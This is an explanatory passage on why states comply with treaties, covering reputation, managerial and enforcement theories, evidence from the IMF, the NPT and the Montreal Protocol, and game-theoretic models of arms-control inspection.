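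Downs and Jones expect reputation to matter most in trade and security, because recessions and security crises put many agreements under strain at once. They admit that little is known about how closely these pressures are correlated. They also expect states to develop separate reputations slowly in security, where a state may go many years before an ally calls on it to keep its word. With so little evidence, other governments may have to judge the state by its conduct elsewhere.

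### Whether the reputation belongs to the state or its government

Treaties bind states, but governments decide whether to keep them. Brewster argues that this weakens reputation as a reason to comply, both because of what the government cares about and because of what outsiders expect.

A government may not count losses that fall on its successors. Suppose that a violation reduces the state's benefits from later agreements by 20 a year, starting next year. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the loss is worth 180 to a state that lasts indefinitely, but only about 34 to a government that expects two more years in office after this one and cares only about that period. A government's concern for reputation may also change during its term. For example, a president who guarded the country's reputation in the first year may care less about it during a re-election campaign. Political parties have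 longer horizons than individual leaders, but they too need to win the next election. Dictators may plan decades ahead when they feel secure, but no more than a month ahead when they face a revolt.

Other states may expect a new government to behave differently. Suppose A's old government was caught cheating, and other states' belief in A's reliability fell to 0.29. After an election, they see a 60 per cent chance that the new leaders will make a clean break. If the new leaders did so, other states would again rate A at 0.8. Their belief therefore rises to 0.4 × 0.29 + 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.6, before the new government has kept a single promise. A president who knows that a successor can repair the damage so easily has less reason to avoid it.

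Brewster's example is the American detention camp at Guantánamo Bay, which many commentators said had damaged the country's reputation for complying with the Geneva Conventions. If other governments blamed President Bush, a successor with different views could repair the damage quickly. It would take longer if they blamed American voters, who would have to elect moderate leaders repeatedly. If they blamed a constitution that gives presidents great freedom in wartime, little would help except constitutional change or a long record of restraint. In that last case, the reputation belongs to the state, but it gives a president little incentive to comply because no single president can do much to change it.

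Guzman replies that whether a new government can escape the old one's record depends on the circumstances. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, adds that the real decision-makers in China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had stayed much the same for a long time, and that foreigners find other countries' domestic politics hard to interpret. Under those conditions, foreigners may do best to judge the state by its record. This argument works less well for democracies, where anyone can watch an election and expect policy to change afterwards.

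### Agreements with many members

In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), Goldsmith and Posner are skeptical of treaties among many states and doubt that reputation sustains them, although they accept that it helps to sustain treaties between two. They argue that a state can have separate reputations for different kinds of agreement, that breaking an obsolete treaty may do its reputation little harm, and that governments also want to be known for things other than keeping treaties. They add that if reputation drove compliance, states would keep all treaties about equally well, which they do not.

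Guzman answers that this would follow only if reputation outweighed everything else, which nobody claims. Ignoring an agreed border may start a war, so states have strong reasons to respect it whatever their reputation. A government may gain by ignoring a human rights treaty, so concern for reputation has more to overcome. Reputation can tip the decision in either case, but compliance rates will still differ. Observers learn nothing when a state breaks an obsolete treaty, because nobody expects anyone to keep it.

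Guzman argues that reputation can support compliance in large agreements because many states are watching. In a treaty with 190 members, all of them can lower their opinion of a violator without harming themselves. Brewster questions how they would act on that opinion. Expelling a violator from the NPT, or keeping it out of the next nuclear agreement, would free the state that the others most want to restrain. Similarly, offering a struggling member of a climate agreement aid or easier targets may do more good than shutting it out. States would have to penalize the violator in other areas, such as trade, but a bad reputation in one area does not easily carry over to another.

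In Guzman's theory, instead of excluding an unreliable state, partners may also penalize it by letting it take part only on stricter terms. In an arms agreement, those terms could be more frequent inspections or a requirement to dismantle equipment before receiving any benefit.

Brewster also complains that the theory is hard to test. In 2002, the Bush administration raised steel tariffs in breach of World Trade Organization rules. The damage to the United States' reputation was large if other states took this as a sign of how it treats all its promises, but close to nothing if they took it as a sign of how governments treat politically sensitive industries. Guzman's theory allows both interpretations, so unless someone measures what other governments believed, it can explain compliance and violation equally well.

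### Reputations for toughness and for threat

Keeping a promise can damage a state's reputation for other qualities, such as toughness. Suppose a government stops building missiles to honour a treaty while a rival is threatening it. Its treaty partners may trust it more, but the rival may conclude that threats work. According to Thompson, Guzman himself accepts that a wish to look tough or be a good ally can override concern for compliance. Guzman also concedes that a pariah state has little reputation left to lose, and that important security interests often outweigh concern for reputation. In his 2002 article, he listed arms agreements among the subjects that international law was unlikely to affect.

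Blandford thinks he conceded too much because he counted only the loss of future treaties. A state caught breaking an arms agreement also looks more dangerous. Others may form alliances against it, build more weapons themselves, or refuse informal help such as military bases and overflight rights. These reactions can hurt the state far more than a worse bargain in some later negotiation. They also matter for a reputation for toughness, because the alliance scholars Blandford relies on say that threatened states have more often joined together against the threat than sided with it.

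New weapons can alarm a state's rivals even without a treaty, but Blandford argues that a treaty sets a limit in advance. Other states have already agreed to tolerate weapons up to that limit, so a state that exceeds it shows that it no longer accepts a restraint it once signed, in a way that many governments can recognise together. When states have stopped taking a treaty seriously, a breach is a poor guide to who is dangerous, and governments find it harder to agree on a response.

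Blandford tests the argument on several periods, from the two World Wars to China's recent rise. One is the start of the Cold War, when, he argues, Soviet violations of the Allies' wartime agreements helped the United States build a new system of alliances. This case is hard to interpret, because the same Soviet conduct put Eastern Europe under Moscow's control and would have frightened Western governments even if no agreement had forbidden it. It is better evidence that states suffer for threatening conduct than that they suffer more when the conduct also breaks a promise.

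### Evidence from debt and from security

Government borrowing offers a cleaner test, since a foreign lender often has no court that can make a state repay. Downs and Jones cite the economist William English, who studied American states that agreed in the 1840s to repay foreign creditors, even though those creditors could no longer sue them in federal courts. English attributes these agreements to the states' expectations about their reputations. Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck built a model of lending to governments in which a borrower's income depends partly on luck. The borrower keeps a good reputation only as long as it gains at least as much from meeting lenders' expectations as from repudiating the debt. Lenders in the model can excuse a default that follows bad luck, much as Guzman's observers draw no conclusion from a violation that any state would have committed.

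The political scientist Michael Tomz extended the study of debt to three centuries in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), which argues that borrowers repay because they care how lenders will judge them. Blandford reports that Brewster drew on this work to argue that a single government can often change a state's reputation. If so, even a strong reputation for repayment can depend partly on who is in office.

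The evidence from security is less favourable. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer studied reputations for resolve, meaning a state's willingness to risk war. Downs and Jones report that he found neither American nor Soviet decision-makers seemed to infer how a state would behave in one area from how it had behaved in another. Resolve differs from reliability in keeping treaties, so this is indirect evidence about arms agreements, but it counts against the idea that a state has a single reputation. Exclusion also seems rare in practice. Brewster cites the legal scholar Gabriella Blum, who observes that even the worst abusers of human rights keep receiving invitations to sign new treaties on the subject.

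Arms control lacks several features of lending. A lender knows on the due date whether the money has arrived, whereas a secret weapons programme may stay hidden for years. A lender can also start with a small loan and lend more as the borrower repays. Downs and Jones expect states to test new partners similarly, starting with minor agreements, but a limit on a decisive weapon may leave no room for a small trial. Turning away a bad borrower makes the lender safer, but states that exclude a violator from an arms agreement may face a larger arsenal.

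A government that dismantles weapons it clearly wanted, in front of inspectors, gives its rivals evidence of its reliability that years of easy compliance could not. It can then ask for better terms in the next agreement, as a borrower with a good record can ask for a lower rate. The value of those terms depends on how much the government will need other states' trust in the future. A state that expects to gain a decisive advantage from a violation may not expect to need much of that trust.

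## Whether treaties change behaviour or only record it

Reciprocity and reputation explain why a government that wants to cheat might not. The American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments seldom want to cheat. There and in their 1995 book, *The New Sovereignty*, they trace most violations to vague texts, weak administrations and the time that change takes, and argue that help and discussion fix these problems better than punishment does. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom call this view the managerial school in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), and reply that states comply because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them. If so, high compliance with existing agreements is weak evidence that states would comply with a demanding one.

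### The managerial view

Chayes and Chayes think governments tend to comply with the treaties they sign. Ministries argue over a text for years before anyone signs it, so the final version usually reflects what they can accept. Officials then follow it as they follow other rules, because reopening a settled question takes time and anyone who proposes an outright violation has to win over colleagues. They offer this tendency to comply as a working assumption because they think nobody could measure it. A count of kept and broken obligations would have to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

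Some apparent violations come from unclear rules. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, early-warning radars had to stand along the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 km inside its border, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that still counted as the edge. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged the Soviet Union to build another radar near Krasnoyarsk, 700 km from the nearest border and pointing across Siberia. Chayes and Chayes accept that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a real breach, and that states sometimes test the limits of a vague rule on purpose.

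Other violations happen because a government can't do what it promised. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but controlling what private companies make or export takes laws, inspectors and money, and even rich countries fall short. Inspectors who examined Iraq's nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War found that it had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, despite both countries' export controls. Change also takes time. The START treaty of 1991 gave the superpowers seven years to make their cuts, so a count of missiles in the second year would have revealed little about whether they meant to comply.

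On this view, the parties need only keep violations at an acceptable level, much as the police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. The ABM Treaty stayed in force through years of dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes count this as a success for patience, but the United States had also tied progress on later arms agreements to the radar, so the Soviet Union had something to lose by keeping it.

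### Why deeper limits need stronger punishment

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good. They compare the managerial school to a school board member who counts wrong notes at orchestra concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals, and in a rival district, which has not. She finds about the same number in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose their commitments, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect the parties to break.

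A numerical example shows why treaties with deeper cuts need more enforcement. Suppose that states A and B would each build 100 missiles in an open race and receive a payoff, R, of 1 a year. The payoff from mutual compliance, C, rises by one point for every ten missiles each state gives up. The gain from cheating, T − C, rises faster, because secretly building back up to 100 gives a bigger advantage over a rival that has fewer missiles. This gain is half the square of each state's cut, measured in tens of missiles, so a cut of 40 gives a gain of 4²/2, or 8 points. If one state cheats, both race for a number of years before returning to the treaty, and the violator loses C − R in each of those years. Both states have a discount factor of 0.8.

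| Missiles each side gives up | C | T | Gain from cheating (T − C) | Loss per year of racing (C − R) | Years of racing needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 | 5 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 60 | 7 | 25 | 18 | 6 | 7 |
| 100 | 11 | 61 | 50 | 10 | No number is enough |

Treaties that make deeper cuts are worth more to both sides but are harder to keep. Even the threat of a permanent arms race cannot sustain a cut of more than 80 missiles. If both governments know that neither will race for more than two years to punish a violation, they will not agree to cut more than 28, and a treaty to cut 60 would fail. An observer who saw them keep every treaty they signed without ever punishing anyone might wrongly conclude that punishment was unnecessary.

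Downs and colleagues find the same pattern in a model of trade between two countries whose tariffs start at 100 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.95, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. No punishment, however long, can sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

Both examples assume a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, a state that trusts the other to comply gains nothing by cheating, and deepening the treaty need not change that. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument "fizzles" if prisoner's dilemmas are as uncommon in practice as the managerial school supposes. In these models, "punishment" also includes simply ceasing to comply, whereas the managerial school mostly objects to sanctions. A scholar could therefore consistently believe that a deep arms treaty needs reciprocity and that sanctions would not help it.

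### What the arms record shows about depth

Many Cold War agreements required little change from what states would have done anyway. The first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly what each superpower already had or was building. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to grow by 40 per cent by 1985.

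Later treaties were deeper. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles and START cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent, yet neither provided for punishing a violator. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts look deep only by comparison with what the old Soviet system would have built, and that system had disappeared. This fits START, which came into force in 1994, better than the INF Treaty, which the Soviet Union signed in 1987 and carried out before it collapsed. The reply also makes the theory hard to refute, because if a deep treaty survives without formal enforcement, a defender can always say that the parties' wishes must have changed.

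Some violations support the argument more firmly, because unclear rules and weak administrations cannot explain them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by about 20 per cent, and both navies must have known what their ships weighed. Downs and colleagues also cite the battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 per cent heavier than announced, but this is a weaker example because Japan had left the treaty before building began. Their other evidence includes eleven international fisheries commissions whose rules developed countries often broke, although they could have afforded to monitor their fleets.

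The managerial school proposes openness as the remedy for secret violations. A state that expects others to discover its cheating expects to gain less from it, and may not cheat even if no one threatens sanctions. This is partly right for missiles, since a rival that discovers a secret build-up can match it. But the state is then deterred by the rival's expected response, which Downs and colleagues count as enforcement.

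Downs and colleagues think many states could keep a deep treaty if they were prepared to enforce it. Goldsmith and Posner doubt this, and Guzman reads them as saying that large treaties can only help states coordinate when no state has a reason to cheat. Thompson places Goldsmith and Posner in the realist tradition, which holds that states comply when they lose nothing by it or when a powerful state promotes compliance. On that account, a treaty with 190 members records what its members and the great powers already wanted.

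### Signing after the change: the IMF dispute

To find out whether a treaty changed behaviour, a researcher has to estimate what its members would have done without it. Comparing them with non-members is not enough, because governments choose whether to join. If the states that sign a weapons ban are the ones that never wanted the weapon, they will comply better than non-members even if the ban has no effect.

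In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons examined a large group of government decisions about Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreement. Members that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions with foreigners. The IMF neither directly rewards members for accepting it nor punishes them for declining. Simmons argued that governments sign to convince investors that they will keep payments free, and that breaking the promise then damages their reputation. After controlling for economic conditions and other measurable differences, she found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

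Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of their yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 per cent. But countries that signed had usually changed their conduct beforehand. The share imposing restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, beginning about four years before signature. After controlling for measurable differences, von Stein found that future signatories behaved no differently in those four years from countries that had already signed. This is partly because IMF staff encouraged governments to remove their restrictions and usually urged them to sign only after they had done so.

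Von Stein also tried to account for unmeasured influences, such as a government's commitment to free markets. Her model has one equation for whether a country signs, another for whether a signatory restricts payments and a third for whether a non-signatory does. If unmeasured influences make a country more likely to sign and less likely to restrict, the errors in the first two equations will be negatively correlated. She found a correlation of −0.53 and concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own, and that studies ignoring these influences had greatly overstated it.

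Simmons and Hopkins (2005) reply in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain. If breaking a treaty would harm a government, only governments that expect to comply should sign, so evidence of screening does not count against constraint. A government may also improve its conduct because it wants to sign, in which case the treaty caused some of the improvement that came before signature. Von Stein doubts this explanation because signatories became somewhat more likely to impose restrictions again soon after signing, which would have damaged a reputation they had worked to build.

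Much of the disagreement is about statistics. Simmons and Hopkins calculate that von Stein's model reduces the maximum effect of signing from 27 percentage points to 13. To see how much of the drop came from unmeasured influences, they ran her model again with the correlations that account for them set to zero. The effect rose only to 16 points, so most of the difference between the two studies came from other choices, such as how each allowed for the time since a country last imposed restrictions. They also point out a technical flaw that prevents her model from giving reliable estimates even with unlimited data. An effect of 13 points is still not small, since a country that lifted its restrictions a year ago has an 11 per cent chance of reimposing them if it has signed, compared with 24 per cent if it hasn't.

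Simmons and Hopkins then used matching, comparing countries that signed with others that had imposed restrictions equally often over the previous four years and were similar in income, trade, democracy and other respects. They found close matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories they could observe for long enough. Signing reduced the probability of restrictions in the following year by 24 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 to 43 points. That range includes both Simmons's original 27 and von Stein's 13. Matching also cannot rule out that a government had decided to liberalise that year and signed for that reason.

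Despite the dispute, a modest effect is more likely than none. This gives the managerial school some support, since other states did little to punish violators. However, Article VIII is an easier promise to keep than a deep limit on weapons, because the banks and importers affected by a restriction soon notice it, and a restriction gives no military advantage over a rival.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

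Nearly all members of the NPT have kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons, but most of them never tried to build any before joining. Even a state that has built weapons may join only after deciding to give them up. South Africa dismantled its small nuclear arsenal before joining the treaty in 1991. Iraq and Libya pursued weapons despite having joined, so the treaty did not screen out every state that wanted a bomb.

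In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the NPT's effect on behaviour from governments' existing willingness to accept such commitments. They estimated that willingness from each state's record of joining other treaties, and adjusted for it when comparing NPT members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence for the treaty than a raw count of compliant members, because it addresses one of the main reasons that count can mislead, which is that willing governments are more likely to join.

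The estimate of the NPT's effect does not settle whether the treaty changes behaviour or only records it. A government's willingness to join treaties on trade or human rights may be a poor guide to whether it privately wants a bomb. Few states have ever had a nuclear weapons programme, so a handful of cases can strongly affect the estimate. The effect of membership is also hard to separate from the effect of pressure from allies. Chayes and Chayes note that in the 1970s the United States made South Korea and Taiwan give up plans for plants to extract plutonium from spent fuel. Both depended on Washington for their security. If a data set records who joined the NPT but not what Washington threatened, the treaty's estimated effect would include some of the effect of that pressure.

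Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that such threats have worked better than they appear to. Since the late 1970s, when American law made sanctions against proliferators credible, the threat of sanctions has mostly deterred states that depended on the United States from starting weapons programmes. The states that went ahead were isolated regimes with little to lose, so sanctions usually failed once imposed. If Miller is right, the NPT's record fits Downs and colleagues' theory well, because enforcement worked by deterring weapons programmes before they began. The treaty may still have contributed by defining which conduct would bring sanctions.

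### The Montreal Protocol

People who think treaties change behaviour and people who think they only record it both cite the Montreal Protocol. The treaty originally required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that consumption.

Downs and colleagues regard the treaty as shallow. They note that most of the early cuts came before it was ratified, and cite economists who think governments had been ready to make those cuts anyway. This reading is reasonable for the 1987 text, but less convincing for the complete phase-out and for developing countries that joined later and had to replace a cheap chemical throughout their industries.

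The managerial school can cite how the parties responded when countries fell behind on reporting. Four years after signature, only about half the parties had fully reported their CFC consumption. The parties set up a group of experts rather than treating this as defiance. The experts found that most of the governments that had failed to report were in developing countries and lacked the technical staff to collect the figures. Chayes and Chayes report that reporting improved once the parties worked on the problem. The protocol was also the first treaty whose parties agreed to pay a substantial part of developing countries' compliance costs. A standing committee handles violations by asking the government concerned for an explanation and a plan to return to compliance.

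The Montreal Protocol also allows for penalties. Its members may not trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out would lose access to most of the world market. Its implementation committee can recommend assistance for a violator, but the parties can also suspend the violator's rights under the treaty, including its trading rights. The parties combined aid and penalties after Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. Foreign donors helped pay to close the factories, while the parties made aid depend on proper reporting and restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals. Russian production ended in 2000, but this case doesn't show whether the aid would have worked without the restrictions.

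A more serious violation came to light in May 2018. CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, had been banned worldwide since 2010, and countries had reported almost no production of it since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked it, but those emissions should have been declining. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues found, in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), that the amount in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, after 2012. Measurements in Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

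In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of how the wind carries gases. They estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, which was about half of the global increase. The stations could not detect emissions from most of the rest of China or many other countries, so the origin of the remainder is less certain.

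The Chinese government inspected foam factories, closed illegal production sites and promised tougher penalties. In 2021, a second study by Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise. The other parties had imposed no trade sanctions.

Persuasion seems to have been enough among states, which looks like a success for the managerial approach, but stopping the violation within China took enforcement. The known culprits were private companies that the government had failed to control, and exposure was enough to make the government act. Assistance had not prevented the violation. The treaty's fund had agreed in 1999 to pay China 150 million dollars to close its CFC production, but some companies later made or bought the chemical anyway because it was cheap and they did not expect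 to be caught. They stopped when Chinese officials began to punish them.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

Both theories predict that states will keep shallow treaties, so more examples of shallow treaties kept without punishment cannot show which theory is right. A better test would use a treaty whose depth researchers can establish independently, for instance from production plans and budgets that governments drew up before negotiations. If states complied with a treaty that required large cuts they had not planned, even though they had much to gain by cheating and did not fear any response, Downs and colleagues would be wrong about that treaty.

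Who violates a treaty also helps show which explanation is right. If the managerial school is right, violations should be most common among poor governments, under vague rules and soon after a treaty takes effect. If Downs and colleagues are right, capable governments should also violate clear rules when they have a lot to gain and little to fear. The reporting failures under the Montreal Protocol fit the first pattern, and the oversized cruisers fit the second. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on European air pollution is another useful case because its limits were clear and its parties had years to prepare. Countries with greater political capacity did not comply better, which counts against the managerial explanation in that case.

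Researchers would learn most from a treaty that changed only one thing at a time, and the rules on oil pollution from tankers came close. From 1954 to 1978, international agreements limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and Downs and colleagues report that discharges were 3 to 30 times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and almost all shipowners complied despite the expense. Inspectors could check tanks in port far more easily than catch a ship discharging oil at sea, which supports the managerial case for openness. But ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about 20,000 dollars a day. Researchers could separate the effect of easier inspection from the threat of detention only if some ports had inspected ships without the power to detain them.

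To separate constraint from selection, researchers need to compare governments that chose a treaty with governments that inherited one. Suppose a leader signs a cap on missiles because she wants fewer of them, and her successor wants more. If he keeps to the cap, her preference for fewer missiles cannot explain his compliance. Researchers would then have to determine whether he complied because officials treated the cap as binding or because he feared how the rival state would respond.

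## How much inspection it takes to deter cheating

Fear of a rival's response keeps a state within a missile cap only if the state expects the rival to notice a breach. The two states have to settle how often inspectors must look and how far anyone can rely on the findings, but they don't need to trust each other.

Much of the theory of verification uses models called inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks on a state that has promised to follow a rule but might gain by breaking it. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces the state to obey the rule. The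 survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also covers auditing and pollution control, where the problem has the same structure.

### Inspecting at random

Suppose that a state gains 1 if it cheats and no inspector comes, loses *b* if an inspector catches it, and gets 0 if it complies. An inspector who comes with probability *p* and never misses a violation makes cheating worth (1 − *p*) − *pb* on average. This falls to zero when

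***p* = 1/(1 + *b*).**

The loss *b* includes everything that follows discovery, such as an arms race, sanctions or worse terms in later agreements. If *b* is 4, inspecting one time in five removes the incentive to cheat. If *b* is 9, one time in ten is enough. If nobody would respond to a violation, *b* is zero, and the inspector would have to inspect every time to leave the state with nothing to gain from cheating.

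Suppose the inspector loses 0.1 from each visit, 1 from an undetected violation, and 0.5 from a detected one, because even a detected violation damages the agreement. When *b* is 4, the payoffs are as follows, with the inspector's first.

| | State complies | State cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | −0.1, 0 | −0.6, −4 |
| **Inspector stays away** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the state always complied, the inspector would have no reason to visit, and the state would then start to cheat. If the state always cheated, the inspector would always visit, and the state would go back to complying. In equilibrium, both sides therefore randomise. The inspector visits with probability 1/5, which leaves the state indifferent between complying and cheating. The state cheats with probability 1/5, which leaves the inspector indifferent between visiting and staying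 away.

In this equilibrium, a heavier penalty reduces inspections but not cheating. The state's rate of cheating depends only on the inspector's payoffs, because the state cheats just often enough to make the inspector indifferent between visiting and not visiting. If *b* rises from 4 to 9, the inspector visits half as often and the state still cheats one time in five. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, describes the same prediction for crime, that heavier punishment should reduce policing but not offences.

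The equilibrium predicts that inspectors monitor less when penalties are higher, but people may not behave this way. In the experiment reported in *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026), participants who deliberately set higher sanctions also chose higher probabilities of detection. The potential offenders did not see a higher sanction as a sign of closer monitoring. The participants were not governments, but the result is a reason to doubt that tougher penalties would lead real inspectors to monitor less.

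### Announcing the plan in advance

The inspector can avoid the problem by committing to a plan before the state acts. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, points out that only the inspector can do this openly, by announcing how often visits will take place, because a state that has promised to comply cannot announce how often it will violate the agreement.

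Suppose the inspector commits to visiting slightly more than one time in five. Cheating now has a negative expected payoff, so the state complies every time. The visits cost the inspector about 0.02 a round on average, and there are no violations. In the equilibrium without commitment, the inspector lost 0.2 a round. The state's expected payoff is zero in both cases. A heavier penalty now helps the inspector, because raising *b* to 9 halves the cost of deterring cheating.

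The inspector's commitment has to be believable. Once the state is complying, inspections cost money and find nothing, so the inspector is tempted to skip some, and a state that suspects this will begin to cheat again. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a version of the game in which the inspector uses a random device, such as a roulette wheel, whose probabilities the state can verify. An international organisation can also commit through its budget, because an inspector who has already received the money for a visit gains little by skipping it. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) treats the number of inspections as given, because agencies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) work with an inspection budget that their members have agreed.

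### A single chance of breakout

The same reasoning applies to a state that has one chance to cheat and win a decisive advantage. Let *d* be the probability that the other party detects the attempt in time to respond. If it does, both states race and the violator gets R. If it doesn't, the violator gets T. Compliance is at least as good when C ≥ *d*R + (1 − *d*)T, which gives

***d* ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).**

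With T at 4, C at 3 and R at 1, the other party needs a one-in-three chance of detecting the attempt to deter it. The discount factor has the same threshold under a grim trigger, where the race was certain to follow but came a year later, while here it comes at once but only with probability *d*. The formula also matches 1/(1 + *b*), since the state would gain one point if it succeeds and lose two if it fails.

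Detection takes time, so the required probability can be turned into a required rate of monitoring. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, does this for a pause in AI development, which a later section examines, but the formula applies to any secret programme. Suppose that once a violation has begun, monitoring turns up proof of it at an average rate of *m* findings a month, with the same chance in every month. The probability of at least one finding within a response window of *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). Setting this equal to (T − C)/(T − R) and solving for *m* gives

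***m* ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / *w*.**

In the example, the logarithm is ln(3/2), or about 0.41. With a window of 12 months, monitoring must produce 0.034 findings a month, or one every 30 months on average. If the window shrinks to 6 months, the required rate doubles.

With a window *w* of 12 months, one finding every 30 months is enough to deter an attempt, because the state would have a two-thirds chance of gaining one point and a one-third chance of losing two. But if the state tried anyway, it would probably succeed. To keep the chance of success below some level β, the rate of findings has to reach ln(1/β)/*w*, which for small β is much higher than the rate needed for deterrence.

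| Response window | Findings per month needed to deter | Findings per month needed to keep success below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.034 | 0.19 |
| 6 months | 0.068 | 0.38 |
| 3 months | 0.135 | 0.77 |

If both governments know the payoffs, the lower rate is enough, since neither will attempt a breakout. In practice, each has to guess what a breakout would be worth to the other. If negotiators believe that T is 4 and it is really 10, they will set a rate that is only about a quarter of the 0.125 needed for deterrence over 12 months. A government that would face disaster if its rival succeeded has good reason to insist on the higher standard, even if it thinks an attempt unlikely.

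The formula also assumes that findings are true, that the violator cannot delay them by hiding its programme better, and that the other side prefers responding to staying restrained (R > S). Gan notes that even with enough monitoring, a race in which both states cheat remains an equilibrium. Each state must also be willing to pay its share of the cost, which it will not do if that share exceeds C − R, the most it can gain from the agreement.

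### Choosing the dates

If a state gains more the longer a violation goes unnoticed, inspectors have to decide when to visit as well as how often. Avenhaus and Krieger analyse a case in which inspectors are certain to discover any violation at the end of a fixed period and may make one extra visit before then. If the period is a year, the extra visit could come at the end of the first, second or third quarter. Without that visit, a plant operator who started cheating at the start of the year would have four quarters before discovery.

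If the operator knows that the extra visit always takes place at mid-year, it can start cheating in January or just after the visit and go two quarters before being caught. The inspectors can shorten this slightly by choosing the date at random, with a probability of 1/3 for the end of the first quarter, 1/2 for the second and 1/6 for the third. The operator can then expect to cheat for 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months, whether it starts in January, April or July. It complies if it would lose more by being caught than it would gain in that time. If the extra visit misses half of all violations, the operator can cheat for an average of eight months even under the inspectors' best plan.

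The probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 do not depend on how much the operator gains from cheating or loses if caught. Avenhaus and Krieger call such a plan robust because inspectors can use it without knowing those gains and losses, although whether it deters the operator still depends on them.

### False alarms

The discussion so far has assumed that only violators set off alarms, but inspectors also raise false alarms at compliant sites. Suppose they inspect 200 sites once each in a year, and one site is violating the agreement. If they detect violations 90 per cent of the time and raise false alarms at 5 per cent of compliant sites, they will raise an average of 0.9 true alarms and about 10 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve will be real.

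A second test can help if its errors are independent of those in the first. If inspectors make an accusation only when both tests indicate a violation, about 62 per cent of their accusations will be correct, but they will catch 81 per cent of violations instead of 90.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. Let α be the probability that a compliant state faces a race because of a false alarm. In the running example, the detection probability *d* must then be at least 1/3 + 2α/3. This minimum rises from 33 per cent with no false alarms to only 37 per cent when α is 5 per cent, but it reaches 67 per cent when α is 50 per cent. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) finds that, under reasonable assumptions, an inspector who announces the procedure in advance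 can still induce a state to comply when false alarms are possible.

Avenhaus and Krieger argue that designers of nuclear inspections should not simply set the rate of false alarms by convention, as medical researchers usually do, because a false accusation can seriously harm both the state and the inspectorate. The designers have to weigh that harm against the harm of missing a violation.

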